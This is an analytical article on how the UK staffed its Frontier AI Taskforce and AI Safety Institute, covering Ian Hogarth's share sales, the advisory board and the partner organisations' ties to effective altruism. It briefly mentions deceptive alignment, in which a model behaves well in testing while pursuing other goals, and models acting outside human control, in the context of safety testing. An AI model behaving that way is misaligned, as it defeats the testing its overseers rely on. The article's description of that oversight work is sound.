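# How the UK staffed its Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute from the AI safety community

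## What the taskforce and the institute were, and who could staff them

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most advanced AI models, usually with the cooperation of the companies that build them, to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or act outside human control. The institute began in the spring of 2023 as a small taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025. At the start, the government had almost nobody who could do this work. It found many of its first researchers and advisers in AI companies, universities and nonprofits that already studied the dangers of advanced AI. Some of those nonprofits had close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic and intellectual movement. People have argued ever since about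 whether the government was acquiring expertise it lacked or letting an industry and a movement into a public body.

### From taskforce to institute

In March 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then a few weeks old, published a white paper, a formal statement of policy. According to Goodwin's *Overview of the UK Government's AI White Paper* (2023), a law firm's summary, the plan rested on five general principles, which existing regulators would apply in their own fields. The UK government explained that the rules would depend on the context in which people used AI and would not target particular technologies. The white paper mentioned existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation, only briefly, but a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) welcomed its promise that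 a central government team would monitor this risk.

Rules about how AI is used are awkward to apply to a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which has thousands of uses, and no existing regulator had the job of examining the model itself. The government had at least an outline of a second project to do that. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, told Parliament that ministers were also setting up a "foundation model taskforce", a joint team of government and industry. A foundation model is a large AI system that people can adapt to many tasks. *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* (Donelan, 2023) presented the team mainly as a way to build British capability.

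On 24 April, ministers announced the funding in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. They promised to spend it on infrastructure for foundation models and on public service procurement, with the first pilots in public services due within six months. Safety was part of the brief from the beginning, and Donelan called it the taskforce's priority. But a reader of the announcement would have expected the taskforce to buy and build AI for hospitals and schools at least as much as to test it for danger.

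By September the emphasis had shifted to evaluating risks. The government had appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, as chair in June, and on 7 September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" was the government's new term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones (Government Office for Science, 2023). In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth described the mission as building a research team inside government that could evaluate the risks of such models. He argued that a neutral third party had to do this because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework".

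Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, a week before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On 2 November, the summit's second day, Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that the taskforce was becoming a more permanent structure. Under the plan in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the taskforce's researchers became the core of the institute, and Hogarth and the advisory board kept their roles. The work on finding uses for AI in the public sector stayed in the department. Ministers also committed to keeping the institute's annual funding at its 2024 to 2025 level until the end of the decade, provided it could continue to show that it needed the money. The hiring of summer 2023 still matters partly because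 the people the government recruited in a hurry before the summit became the founding staff of a long-term institution.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor in the Labour government elected the previous summer, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a Commons committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at Nottingham, objects that the change pushed harms such as bias and discrimination out of view, and ties this to the American government's priorities at the time.

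On 22 July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT and shared out its functions. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. Responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), and it remains there now. The reorganisation also created an "AI Taskforce" to drive the government's AI strategy. This taskforce is unrelated to the 2023 one, despite the similar name.

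### What the institute does, and what it cannot do

Most of the institute's work is evaluation, which means structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, described the methods in *Our First Year*, written for its first anniversary in November 2024. Automated benchmarks use hundreds of questions to gauge a model's abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through detailed scenarios with the model. Human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, measure whether AI helps novices or students do a potentially harmful task. Ilott and Leung reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models by then, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that had cooperated.

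The institute also does and funds research on making AI safer, and it releases free software, including Inspect, a testing platform that other governments and some AI developers use. Its findings go to ministers and officials. In September 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, relied on them in a statement to Parliament. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reported that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. The institute keeps much of its work private because publishing detailed results on weapons or hacking would be dangerous. Outsiders therefore have to take much of it on trust, which makes it more important who the testers are.

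The institute's legal position is weak. The taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department's top official answered for the taskforce's spending, its ministers answered to Parliament, and taskforce appointees were subject to the ordinary rules on conflicts of interest and later employment. The institute inherited this status. It is not a regulator, as DSIT said at the start, and it does not certify models as safe or decide whether a company may release one.

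The institute also cannot make a company hand over a model. Its access began with a promise from the leading companies, announced by Sunak in 2023, to give the taskforce priority access to their systems. IAPP's *King’s Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* records that Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. Ministers also said they would put the institute on a statutory footing. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes that plan as aiming to strengthen a *voluntary* role with developers, so it might not have given the institute a power to compel them. No bill followed, and the legislative programme of May 2026 contained none. Narayan was still promising in October to legislate "wherever necessary".

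In the autumn of 2026, the institute's reliance on goodwill left it without access to new models when the White House asked the frontier labs to withhold them until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it took 17 days to restore access. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the institute's lack of power to require access among ten gaps in British AI policy. It concluded that the institute's work so far had depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent. In 2023 both depended on the same few companies.

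### A small pool of candidates

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field and had paused a PhD to join in April. The comparison comes from a report that was also a recruitment appeal, so Hogarth had good reason to make it striking. It covers only one department, leaving out the Downing Street data science team, which was already helping the taskforce with computing, and any expertise in the intelligence agencies. Still, nobody has identified a group of civil servants elsewhere in government who knew how to test a frontier model.

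The shortage arose partly because few organisations can afford the computing power to train the largest models. Most people who had trained one therefore worked for frontier labs, the companies that build such models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Testing was nearly as concentrated. DSIT noted in November 2023 that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that most of this work happened inside the leading companies, and that no outsider could verify the results. One exception was the nonprofit ARC Evals, which had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Some university groups also had relevant skills, but academics rarely had the same access to the models.

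The labs were also competing for these people, with far more money than a government department. Hogarth called them "some of the hardest people to hire in the world". By September the taskforce had still recruited researchers with experience at Microsoft, DeepMind, UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and two nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. It had more than 30 technical researchers by the following May, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and over a hundred by October 2026.

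How scarce the expertise was depends partly on the job. Very few people could probe an unreleased model for signs that it might deceive its operators. But the institute's founding document also listed biased outputs, privacy harms, effects on democracy and the security of safeguards among its early concerns, and Britain had plenty of people who had worked on those. The document also named the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as places to build on, and mentioned auditing and safety-critical infrastructure as fields to draw methods from. So scarcity is a good explanation for hiring from labs and safety nonprofits to do the most specialised testing, but a poorer one for letting the same people decide which risks deserved testing, if that happened.

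### The safety community and effective altruism

The nonprofits on Hogarth's list belong to what insiders call the AI safety community, the researchers, organisations and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Their main worry is catastrophic risk, which includes AI-assisted biological weapons, major cyberattacks, loss of human control and, at the extreme, existential risk. The community overlaps with the frontier labs, which employ their own safety researchers, and people move between the two.

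The AI safety community also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that formed around a group of Oxford philosophers about 2010. Its members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Many first focused on global poverty, but over the following decade a large part of the movement came to see advanced AI as one of the most important problems, and donors began funding work on it. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became Coefficient Giving in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was another major donor. Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI had all received Open Philanthropy grants before the taskforce existed.

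These facts alone do not show that a given recruit was "an effective altruist". Some researchers identify with the movement, go to its conferences and chose their careers on its advice. Others have worked on a grant from one of its funders without sharing its philosophy. Many people also worry about catastrophic risk with no tie to the movement at all. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, reached that view after a lifetime in neural network research. An employer's grant history is weak evidence of what an employee believes, and weaker evidence of what that person did in office.

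### What capture would mean here

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to oversee. It seldom involves bribery. Officials may own shares in the firms they deal with, or hope to work for them later. They may need the firms' cooperation too much to risk offending them. Or they may have spent so long among the same colleagues that the industry's assumptions seem like common sense.

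Capture would take a different form at the institute, which regulates nobody and has no say over product releases. A captured institute could soften or withhold a finding, or advise ministers that legislation was unnecessary, any of which would suit the companies. The suspicion about effective altruism is a separate one, that people from one movement would steer public money and attention towards the risks it already cared about, at the expense of other risks. That could happen without benefiting the companies, since many in the safety community want much tighter rules for frontier labs.

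This staffing could have been a sensible use of scarce expertise, a form of capture, or both. Someone from a frontier lab may be the best candidate a government has, but it would still be unwise to let that person handle the lab's test results while holding its shares. A recruit's background is a reason to look for a conflict of interest, but establishing one requires evidence of what the person owned, which decisions they took part in and what the institute did as a result.

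## Ian Hogarth's appointment as chair and the sale of his AI investments

Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's first chair, owned shares in Anthropic, a company whose models the taskforce wanted to test. Two months before his appointment, he published an essay warning that the race between such companies was dangerous. The government had him sell the shares under a written agreement and kept the terms private for sixteen months.

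### An investor who wanted to slow the race

Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge and specialised in machine learning for his master's degree. According to *Ian Hogarth*, a profile by the technology conference Slush, he co-founded the concert-alert service Songkick in 2007 and, as its chief executive, took it to 12 million monthly users. He then became an investor, at first with his own money, and in 2021 set up the venture capital firm Plural with Taavet Hinrikus, a co-founder of the payments company Wise. ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?* reported that he had backed more than 40 start-ups, many of them in AI. He was also a visiting professor at University College London, and since 2018 he and Nathan Benaich had written the annual *State of AI* report, which reviews the year's research, business, politics and safety work.

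Hogarth's essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" appeared in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. He used "God-like AI" to mean a machine that was more intelligent than people and could learn without supervision and transform the world around it. He argued that a few companies were racing to build one without knowing how to control it, and that governments should intervene.

City AM's *AI Security Institute chair moves investment firm away from UK* links the appointment to this essay, which Hogarth wrote after a dinner party with AI experts. That may be right, but the newspaper's only evidence is that the appointment followed the essay. The UK government's announcement of 18 June 2023, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, does not mention the essay. It attributes his selection to his commercial experience and his connections across the AI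 sector, connections that were also the source of his conflicts of interest.

### A direct appointment

Hogarth reported to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official register of his interests, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024), calls him a "ministerial direct appointee". This route into public office is looser than most. The UK government's *Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2024), guidance that replaced a 2022 note during Hogarth's first term, allows a minister to hold an open competition or instead use a search firm or an internal shortlist. The Commissioner for Public Appointments, who oversees recruitment to many public bodies, has no role. The June announcement describes no competition and names no other candidates.

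Under the guidance, such appointments are mainly for short advisory roles. Appointees are not civil servants and cannot hold executive authority, and a senior official must control the budget. These limits fit poorly with the announcement, which promised a taskforce modelled on the 2020 Vaccine Taskforce (whose chair, Kate Bingham, was also a venture capitalist), with "delegated authority" and a chair who could make decisions quickly. Hogarth's role was formally advisory, but officials expected him to take part in decisions, since they made him promise to stay out of some of them.

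Hogarth was probably unpaid. The guidance makes that the norm. A department's top official can approve a fee, but neither the announcement nor the register mentions one. In December 2025 DSIT was asked in Parliament what it paid each of its direct appointees. The minister's reply, Murray (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, gave dates and time commitments but no pay for anyone. Since March 2026 the Cabinet Office has required announcements of new appointments to include any pay, but departments need not disclose it for old ones, as the minister Nick Thomas-Symonds (2026) explained in *Public Appointments*.

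Murray's reply also put the chair's commitment at ten days a year. That figure covers only Hogarth's last listed term, when the institute had full-time management, and he almost certainly spent more time than that building the taskforce. It shows that the job had become a sideline to Plural by his last term.

The register's table of appointments lists Hogarth's start date as 12 June 2023, but its section on conflicts dates his appointment to 14 June. His first term ran for exactly eighteen months from the earlier date, which is about as long as the guidance normally allows before an extension. On 18 October 2024, *Appointment of UK AI safety institute's chief due to end in December* (Krupa and Hersey, 2024) reported that the approaching end of his term could disrupt the institute's work. Ministers then renewed his appointment twice, first until 9 February 2025 and then until 9 December 2025.

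It is unclear whether Hogarth remained chair after that. Murray listed the appointment among those that had ended, but the AI Security Institute's website still listed him as chair in June 2026. Either ministers had reappointed him with little publicity or the page was out of date. When the government made Jade Leung vice-chair that September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) did not name the chair.

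### The conflict agreement

Sarah Munby, the permanent secretary (most senior official) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, negotiated the agreement with Hogarth. Its terms are in the register that the department last updated in February 2025.

The first step was to decide which of his investments overlapped with the taskforce's work. The June 2023 announcement had already mentioned selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. Four companies met the test, and Hogarth sold his shares in three of them. He also sold his stake in Faculty, which officials had judged outside the taskforce's scope.

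| Company | Business | Within scope? | What Hogarth did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Builds frontier models | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Conjecture | AI safety research and development | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Lakera | Security tools for AI applications | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Stability AI | Builds image-generating and other models | Yes | Arranged to make no personal gain |
| Faculty | AI services, including for government | No | Sold his shares anyway |

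These holdings gave Hogarth conflicting incentives. Shares in Anthropic or Stability AI gave him a reason to be lenient with companies that build models. Conjecture and Lakera stood to benefit if governments and businesses became more worried about AI, so investments in them gave him a reason to emphasise its dangers. Officials were right to count both kinds of holding as conflicts of interest.

Officials looked at whether a company's business overlapped with what the taskforce studied. The Faculty sale shows a gap in that test, because a company without such an overlap could still earn money from the taskforce as a supplier, and Faculty sold AI services to government. While he held Faculty shares, Hogarth would have had to stand aside from any decision about buying from the company. Selling them removed that conflict and went further than the agreement required.

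The arrangement for Stability AI is harder to judge. DSIT discloses only that Hogarth will receive no personal financial gain from the shareholding, without explaining why he did not sell it or where any proceeds would go. "No gain" could mean that he gives up the full value of the shares or only any profit above what he paid. If it means only the profit, he would still have had a modest reason to want the company to survive.

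Under the remaining terms, Hogarth agreed to recuse himself from procurement decisions involving any company in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information from the role with his outside interests. He could keep working at Plural, but could not take part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also could not keep a direct economic interest in such companies, except as a passive minority investor in a fund.

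### What the price rule cost him

Shares in a private company can take months to sell, and an AI company's value could change a great deal in that time, partly because of British government actions. The agreement therefore fixed the price, and Hogarth sold his shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair.

Suppose that Hogarth held £100,000 of Anthropic shares in June 2023, and that the company was then worth a round $5 billion. Fortune (2025) put its value at about $60 billion in February 2025, the latest possible date for the sale because DSIT last updated the register that month. The company's value would have risen twelvefold between those dates. The share price would have risen by less, because Anthropic issued new shares to later investors and each old share came to represent a smaller part of the company. If this dilution left each share worth a third less than it would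 otherwise have been, the share price would have risen eightfold and the holding would have been worth £800,000. Hogarth would have received £100,000 and given up £700,000.

Both the starting value and the dilution are assumptions, and the real sum could be very different. The register doesn't list stake sizes, sale dates or prices. If Hogarth sold in the autumn of 2023, he may have given up little. He also kept whatever the shares had gained before June 2023, which was reasonable because he had made that money as a private investor.

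The rule is good because it works before the sale goes through. Once the price is fixed, a chair who still holds the shares gains nothing if a flattering test result or a friendly policy raises their value. Under an ordinary promise to sell within six months, the chair could still profit from such a rise until the shares were sold.

If a company's value had fallen, a sale at the June 2023 price would have spared Hogarth the loss, assuming anyone was willing to pay that price. If the value had risen, the gain would have gone to the buyer, who would have got the shares at a discount. Nothing suggests that Hogarth did anyone a favour, but a discounted sale to a friend or business partner would raise the question of whether he had. DSIT has not named the buyers, and outsiders cannot tell from the register whether he knew them.

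### Sixteen months without a public register

The June 2023 announcement noted briefly that Hogarth had agreed to sell some holdings, but it named no companies. On 12 September he gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was investigating large language models. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) lists him as a witness in the same session as Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy. DSIT had not yet disclosed that Hogarth had invested in Stability AI.

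Ten days later the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote to DSIT to ask what it had done about Hogarth's conflicts of interest. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October, four months after he started, that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement setting out the measures, but that the statement was "commercially sensitive" and should not be public. She wrote that she had reviewed his direct and indirect holdings in detail and that the two of them "are putting in place appropriate mitigations for each one". According to the June announcement, the measures would take effect from the start of his role, and the register dates the agreement to 14 June. These accounts are compatible if Hogarth accepted the terms in June and spent the following months carrying them out, as tends to happen when selling private shares. But Munby's letter suggests that some of the work was unfinished less than two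 weeks before the Bletchley summit.

Munby had a fair argument for some secrecy. A buyer who knows that the seller has to sell can push for a lower price, and the companies may not want their shareholders' business made public. Those reasons justify withholding the prices and the sizes of the stakes, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding the companies' names, which DSIT eventually published without the other details. It could have published the names as soon as the sales were complete, and earlier for Stability AI, where there was no sale to protect.

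The register appeared on 18 October 2024, a day short of a year after Munby's letter. By then the taskforce had become a long-term institution and Hogarth's first term had less than two months left. Because of the delay, Parliament and the press had to take the department's word for the arrangement during the period when he had most influence over what the new body would be. The delay is not evidence that he misused the post.

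Hogarth declared other financial interests that officials decided were unrelated to the institute's work, and the register does not list them. The same goes for investments made by his wife, who runs a carbon-removal company. Officials may well have been right about all of these, but the agreement depends on their judgement, and outsiders have to trust it because they can see only the companies that officials considered related. What counted as related also had to change as the institute grew. Munby promised regular checks as the taskforce's work developed, but the register does not record the results.

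### What he kept

Selling the shares removed the most direct way Hogarth could have profited from going easy on a company. He remained a general partner at Plural, and City AM reported that he had controlled 20 per cent of its British management company until the firm moved its headquarters to Estonia. Plural's investments included Robin, an AI company, and Phasecraft, a quantum software company that Hogarth also chaired. He had led Plural's investment in Unitary, which uses AI to detect harmful content online, and sat on Unitary's board.

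The register does not identify any Plural company as directly within the institute's scope. Unitary, a Plural company, made content moderation tools, while the agreement was aimed at tools for making AI models safe, so there was a case for leaving Unitary out. But the two markets are close enough that another official might have included it.

A larger problem is that the chair of a body that tests unreleased models can learn, months before the market does, what those models will be able to do. Hogarth promised not to pass such information to Plural, and there is no published evidence that he broke that promise. But he could not forget what he knew when considering, for example, a start-up unrelated to AI safety whose product the next generation of models would make worthless. His recusal at Plural would not have applied, because it covered only companies within the institute's scope. It is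 hard to see how he could have avoided this conflict without leaving Plural.

The agreement also did not cover friendships and professional loyalties. Hogarth had spent years among the founders and researchers whose work the taskforce was going to assess, and conflict rules seldom try to regulate such ties. His recusal covered only procurement from companies in which he had a financial interest, so he could still discuss the test results of a company whose shares he had just sold. Banning him from discussing Anthropic once he had no money in it would have been severe, and would have prevented the taskforce's chair from talking about one of the three most important labs. A shorter ban, perhaps until the institute had its own senior scientists, might have been worthwhile.

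Hogarth's beliefs are a separate issue from his investments, because ministers could read his views in a national newspaper before they hired him. Someone who thinks companies may be close to building an uncontrollable machine will want a government team to investigate that first. This is a policy preference, and ministers are entitled to appoint people who share theirs. It could still distort the institute's choice of subjects, and selling his shares would not prevent that.

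### The case for choosing him anyway

The government needed someone who could identify strong machine learning researchers and persuade them to take public sector jobs, which is similar to what early-stage investors do. James Clough, a co-founder of Robin, made this argument in UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce*, praising Hogarth's ability to spot talent and build organisations. Robin is among Plural's holdings, so Clough was not a neutral judge. Ed Stacey of the venture firm IQ Capital was only "cautiously supportive". He worried that the taskforce might slow innovation by certifying models through an opaque process like the one for medicines.

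The hiring record is better evidence than either of them. By February 2024, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute*, there were 23 technical researchers, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led a research team on AI alignment at Google DeepMind, had joined. Another chair with the same budget and the Prime Minister's backing might have done as well. But the obvious alternatives had drawbacks too. A senior employee of a frontier lab would have had a worse conflict of interest than Hogarth's, and a career civil servant would have started without the contacts, with the summit less than five months away.

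This is a good argument for appointing Hogarth and for making him sell his shares, but it does not explain why he had to remain a partner in a firm that invests in AI. The likely reason is that few people would give up a business for a temporary post that probably paid nothing. Ministers could have advertised a full-time, salaried job and required the appointee to give up outside business. That would have taken up time before the summit, and they might have lost Hogarth.

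## The advisory board and the partner organisations

While Hogarth was recruiting staff, he also announced seven outside advisers in September 2023 and had eleven partner organisations by the end of October. The largest group of advisers came from national security, and only one adviser had made a career in the AI safety community. The partners were closer to that community, and most of the nonprofits among them had received money from Open Philanthropy.

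### Seven advisers

Two of the advisers were AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Paul Christiano had led OpenAI's research on language model alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend. He had since co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit.

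Three board members held senior national security posts. Anne Keast-Butler ran GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and Matt Collins was the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security. Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security, had earlier been a technology entrepreneur and venture capitalist.

The other two board members were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, the vice-chair. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who want to start technology companies. He was also the Prime Minister's representative for the Bletchley summit and chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research.

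Christiano was the only board member who had made his career in AI safety. Bengio was also worried about catastrophic risk by 2023, but like Hinton he came to that view after decades of building neural networks. The board's membership is therefore poor evidence that effective altruists had taken control of the advice the taskforce received.

The board's membership is better evidence of a narrow view of what AI safety involved. None of the seven members specialised in discrimination, privacy or workers' rights, although the institute's founding document soon listed biased outputs and privacy harms among its early concerns. Stokes-Lampard came closest, because she could describe how AI affects patients. She told the University of Birmingham, where she is a professor, that she was "relieved that health and care are being factored into the thinking".

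The Frontier AI Taskforce promised to announce more members of its advisory board, but the government gave little publicity to any who joined. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute described a board "including – but not limited to" Bengio, Keast-Butler and Collins. By June 2026 its website listed only Bengio.

### What the board could decide

No public source suggests that the board had any decision-making power. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a written statement by Donelan, welcomed seven advisers who would "guide and shape" the taskforce's work. *Artificial Intelligence* (Camrose, 2023), a minister's answer to a question in the Lords, made the more modest claim that the board would "help to guide" safety research before the summit. The official press release, which survives in Security On Screen's *Industry and national security heavyweights to power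 UK's Frontier AI Taskforce*, used Donelan's phrase and added that members would share advice in their own fields and help develop new approaches to AI's risks. Donelan's statement instead gave formal control of the taskforce's civil servants to a senior official who reported to the permanent secretary.

The seven advisers had no formal power but could still have had a lot of influence, especially while the new taskforce was choosing its first projects. The public record does not show whether they did. No minutes, attendance lists or count of meetings appear to be public. In October 2023 an MP asked for the terms of reference of both the taskforce and the AI Council, an older advisory body that the government had just disbanded. The minister's reply, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (Scully, 2023), explained how long council members could serve but gave no terms of reference for the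 taskforce. It also did not answer the MP's question about whether any council members had joined the taskforce.

Until that year, DSIT had a more open advisory board at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a unit within the department. The CDEI published minutes showing who attended, who sent apologies and what they discussed. A former member told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the board had filled its seats through the standard public appointments process. The board had industry ties, as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was a member, but outsiders could see that he was on it and which meetings he missed.

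A board that includes the head of GCHQ has good reason to withhold parts of its minutes, but not the number of times it met. If seven people with demanding jobs met only two or three times, that would settle much of the argument about their influence.

The board was set up for a short-lived taskforce and kept its role when the taskforce became a permanent institute. It still had no published terms.

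### Advisers with interests in the partners

ARC Evals, one of the taskforce's first partners, was then a team within Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. In his September report, Hogarth introduced Christiano as an adviser and ARC Evals as a partner a few paragraphs apart, without mentioning the connection.

The taskforce could easily have chosen ARC Evals without prompting from Christiano, since hardly anyone else outside the labs had tested unreleased models. But he had an obvious interest in how the partnership went and should have stayed out of any discussion of it. Munby told the Lords committee that every taskforce appointment followed the department's normal conflicts policy, which probably required Christiano to declare the link. No such declaration appears to be public. IBTimes UK's *Britain's AI task force aims to tackle cybersecurity threats* reported that members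 had joined in an individual capacity and under some restriction on procurement, but the wording is too garbled to show what the restriction was.

Clifford's interests are better documented because of a freedom of information request. In September 2024 a member of the public asked about people who held both government posts and shares in Faculty, a taskforce partner. DSIT's *Response* (2024), published on 10 October, made Clifford's declaration public for the first time. Hogarth's register followed eight days later.

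*Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, a DSIT document updated in February 2025, lists dozens of investments and marks his Faculty shares as "now divested in full", without giving a date. The conditions of his next government job, as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities from January 2025, required him to try to sell those shares for no more than they were worth when he signed. So he probably still owned them at the start of 2025, more than a year after Faculty became a partner.

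Hogarth had agreed to stand aside from buying decisions involving companies he held shares in, and he sold his stake in Faculty. The register lists no equivalent conditions for Clifford's board seat. A lighter rule makes sense for someone who only gives advice, but less sense for Clifford, who was vice-chair and was also preparing the summit where the taskforce would present its first results.

Clifford had also invested in Plural Platform, a fund run by Hogarth's venture firm, and in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chaired. As vice-chair, Clifford was one of the people best placed to challenge Hogarth, and he had a financial interest in Hogarth's business, though neither investment gave him a clear reason to favour a particular AI lab. He also declared that a relative worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research group, and had been on secondment to DSIT.

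The register dates Clifford's membership from 3 November 2023, two months after the government announced it, probably because DSIT counted from the institute's launch. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026), updated in January 2026, still listed him as vice-chair. Later that year he took a job at Anthropic, as The Stack reported in *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*.

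### Eleven partners in eight weeks

Hogarth's September report named four partners: ARC Evals, Trail of Bits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for AI Safety. It added that the taskforce would be "engaging with" Redwood Research and RAND, and by late October Hogarth counted both as partners. In mid-October the government added three companies, Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific. Apollo Research and OpenMined brought the total to eleven on 30 October.

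| Partner | Type | What it was to do | Open Philanthropy grant by end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | AI safety nonprofit | Assess risks just beyond the abilities of current models | Yes, to its parent |
| Center for AI Safety | AI safety nonprofit | Connect the taskforce with other scientists before the summit | Yes |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Governance nonprofit | Develop tests of social effects | None known |
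| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity company | Study how frontier AI affects cybersecurity | None known |
| Redwood Research | AI safety nonprofit | Help with the risk assessments | Yes |
| RAND | Policy research nonprofit | Help with the risk assessments | Yes |
| Advai | AI testing company | Find weaknesses in AI systems | None known |
| Faculty | AI services company | Measure how far a model could help a novice do harm | None known |
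| Gryphon Scientific | Life sciences consultancy | Contribute scientific expertise, chiefly on biosecurity | None known |
| Apollo Research | AI safety organisation | Study how people might lose control of AI | Yes |
| OpenMined | Software nonprofit | Build shared infrastructure for safety research | Yes |

The Frontier AI Taskforce wanted Apollo to help it understand deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing some other goal. Few people were studying this in 2023, and nearly all of them belonged to the safety community.

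Other tasks drew on older professions. Gryphon had long advised governments on biological risks. Carruthers (2023) wrote in *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce* that Advai had grown out of contracts with the Ministry of Defence. Faculty had worked for the British government for nearly a decade, and CFOtech UK reported that its earlier projects included detecting Islamic State propaganda online. Among the partner organisations, as on the advisory board, security specialists were at least as prominent as people from the safety movement.

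The word "partner" covered different kinds of work. North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), a repost of the government's announcement, describes "new contracts" with Advai, Gryphon and Faculty. The Collective Intelligence Project lent the taskforce its two founders. The Center for AI Safety mostly made introductions. Counting partners is therefore a poor way to measure influence, because an organisation that designs a test has more chance to shape the result than one that suggests whom to invite to a meeting.

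Hogarth reported that the network had doubled to more than 20 organisations by February 2024. He named only three of the new ones: Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse. All three were helping to build evaluations.

### Did three in four have effective altruist funding?

In autumn 2023, Byline Times (2023) wrote that effective altruism's "fingerprints and funding" were all over research on the risks of frontier AI. Other press coverage reported that three of the taskforce's first four partners had money from the movement. Trail of Bits is a commercial consultancy, so the three were presumably ARC Evals, the Center for AI Safety and the Collective Intelligence Project.

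The Center for AI Safety and ARC are clear cases, because Open Philanthropy had funded both. Both had also taken money from the charitable foundation of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, ARC said it would return its grant. The Collective Intelligence Project is a less certain case. It has no known Open Philanthropy grant, so the press count is right only if another donor in the movement had supported it.

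Four organisations is also a very small sample for a percentage. Redwood and RAND appeared in the same September report and both had Open Philanthropy grants, so including them would have raised the press count from three out of four to five out of six.

The October additions lowered the share again, to less than three quarters but still more than half. Six of the eleven partners (55 per cent) had known Open Philanthropy grants, or seven (64 per cent) counting the Collective Intelligence Project. Including grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives away much of his money, could only raise these figures.

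The difference between nonprofits and companies is much larger. If Apollo counts as a nonprofit, six of the seven nonprofits had received Open Philanthropy money, while none of the four companies is known to have received any. The early count was high largely because three of the first four partners were nonprofits.

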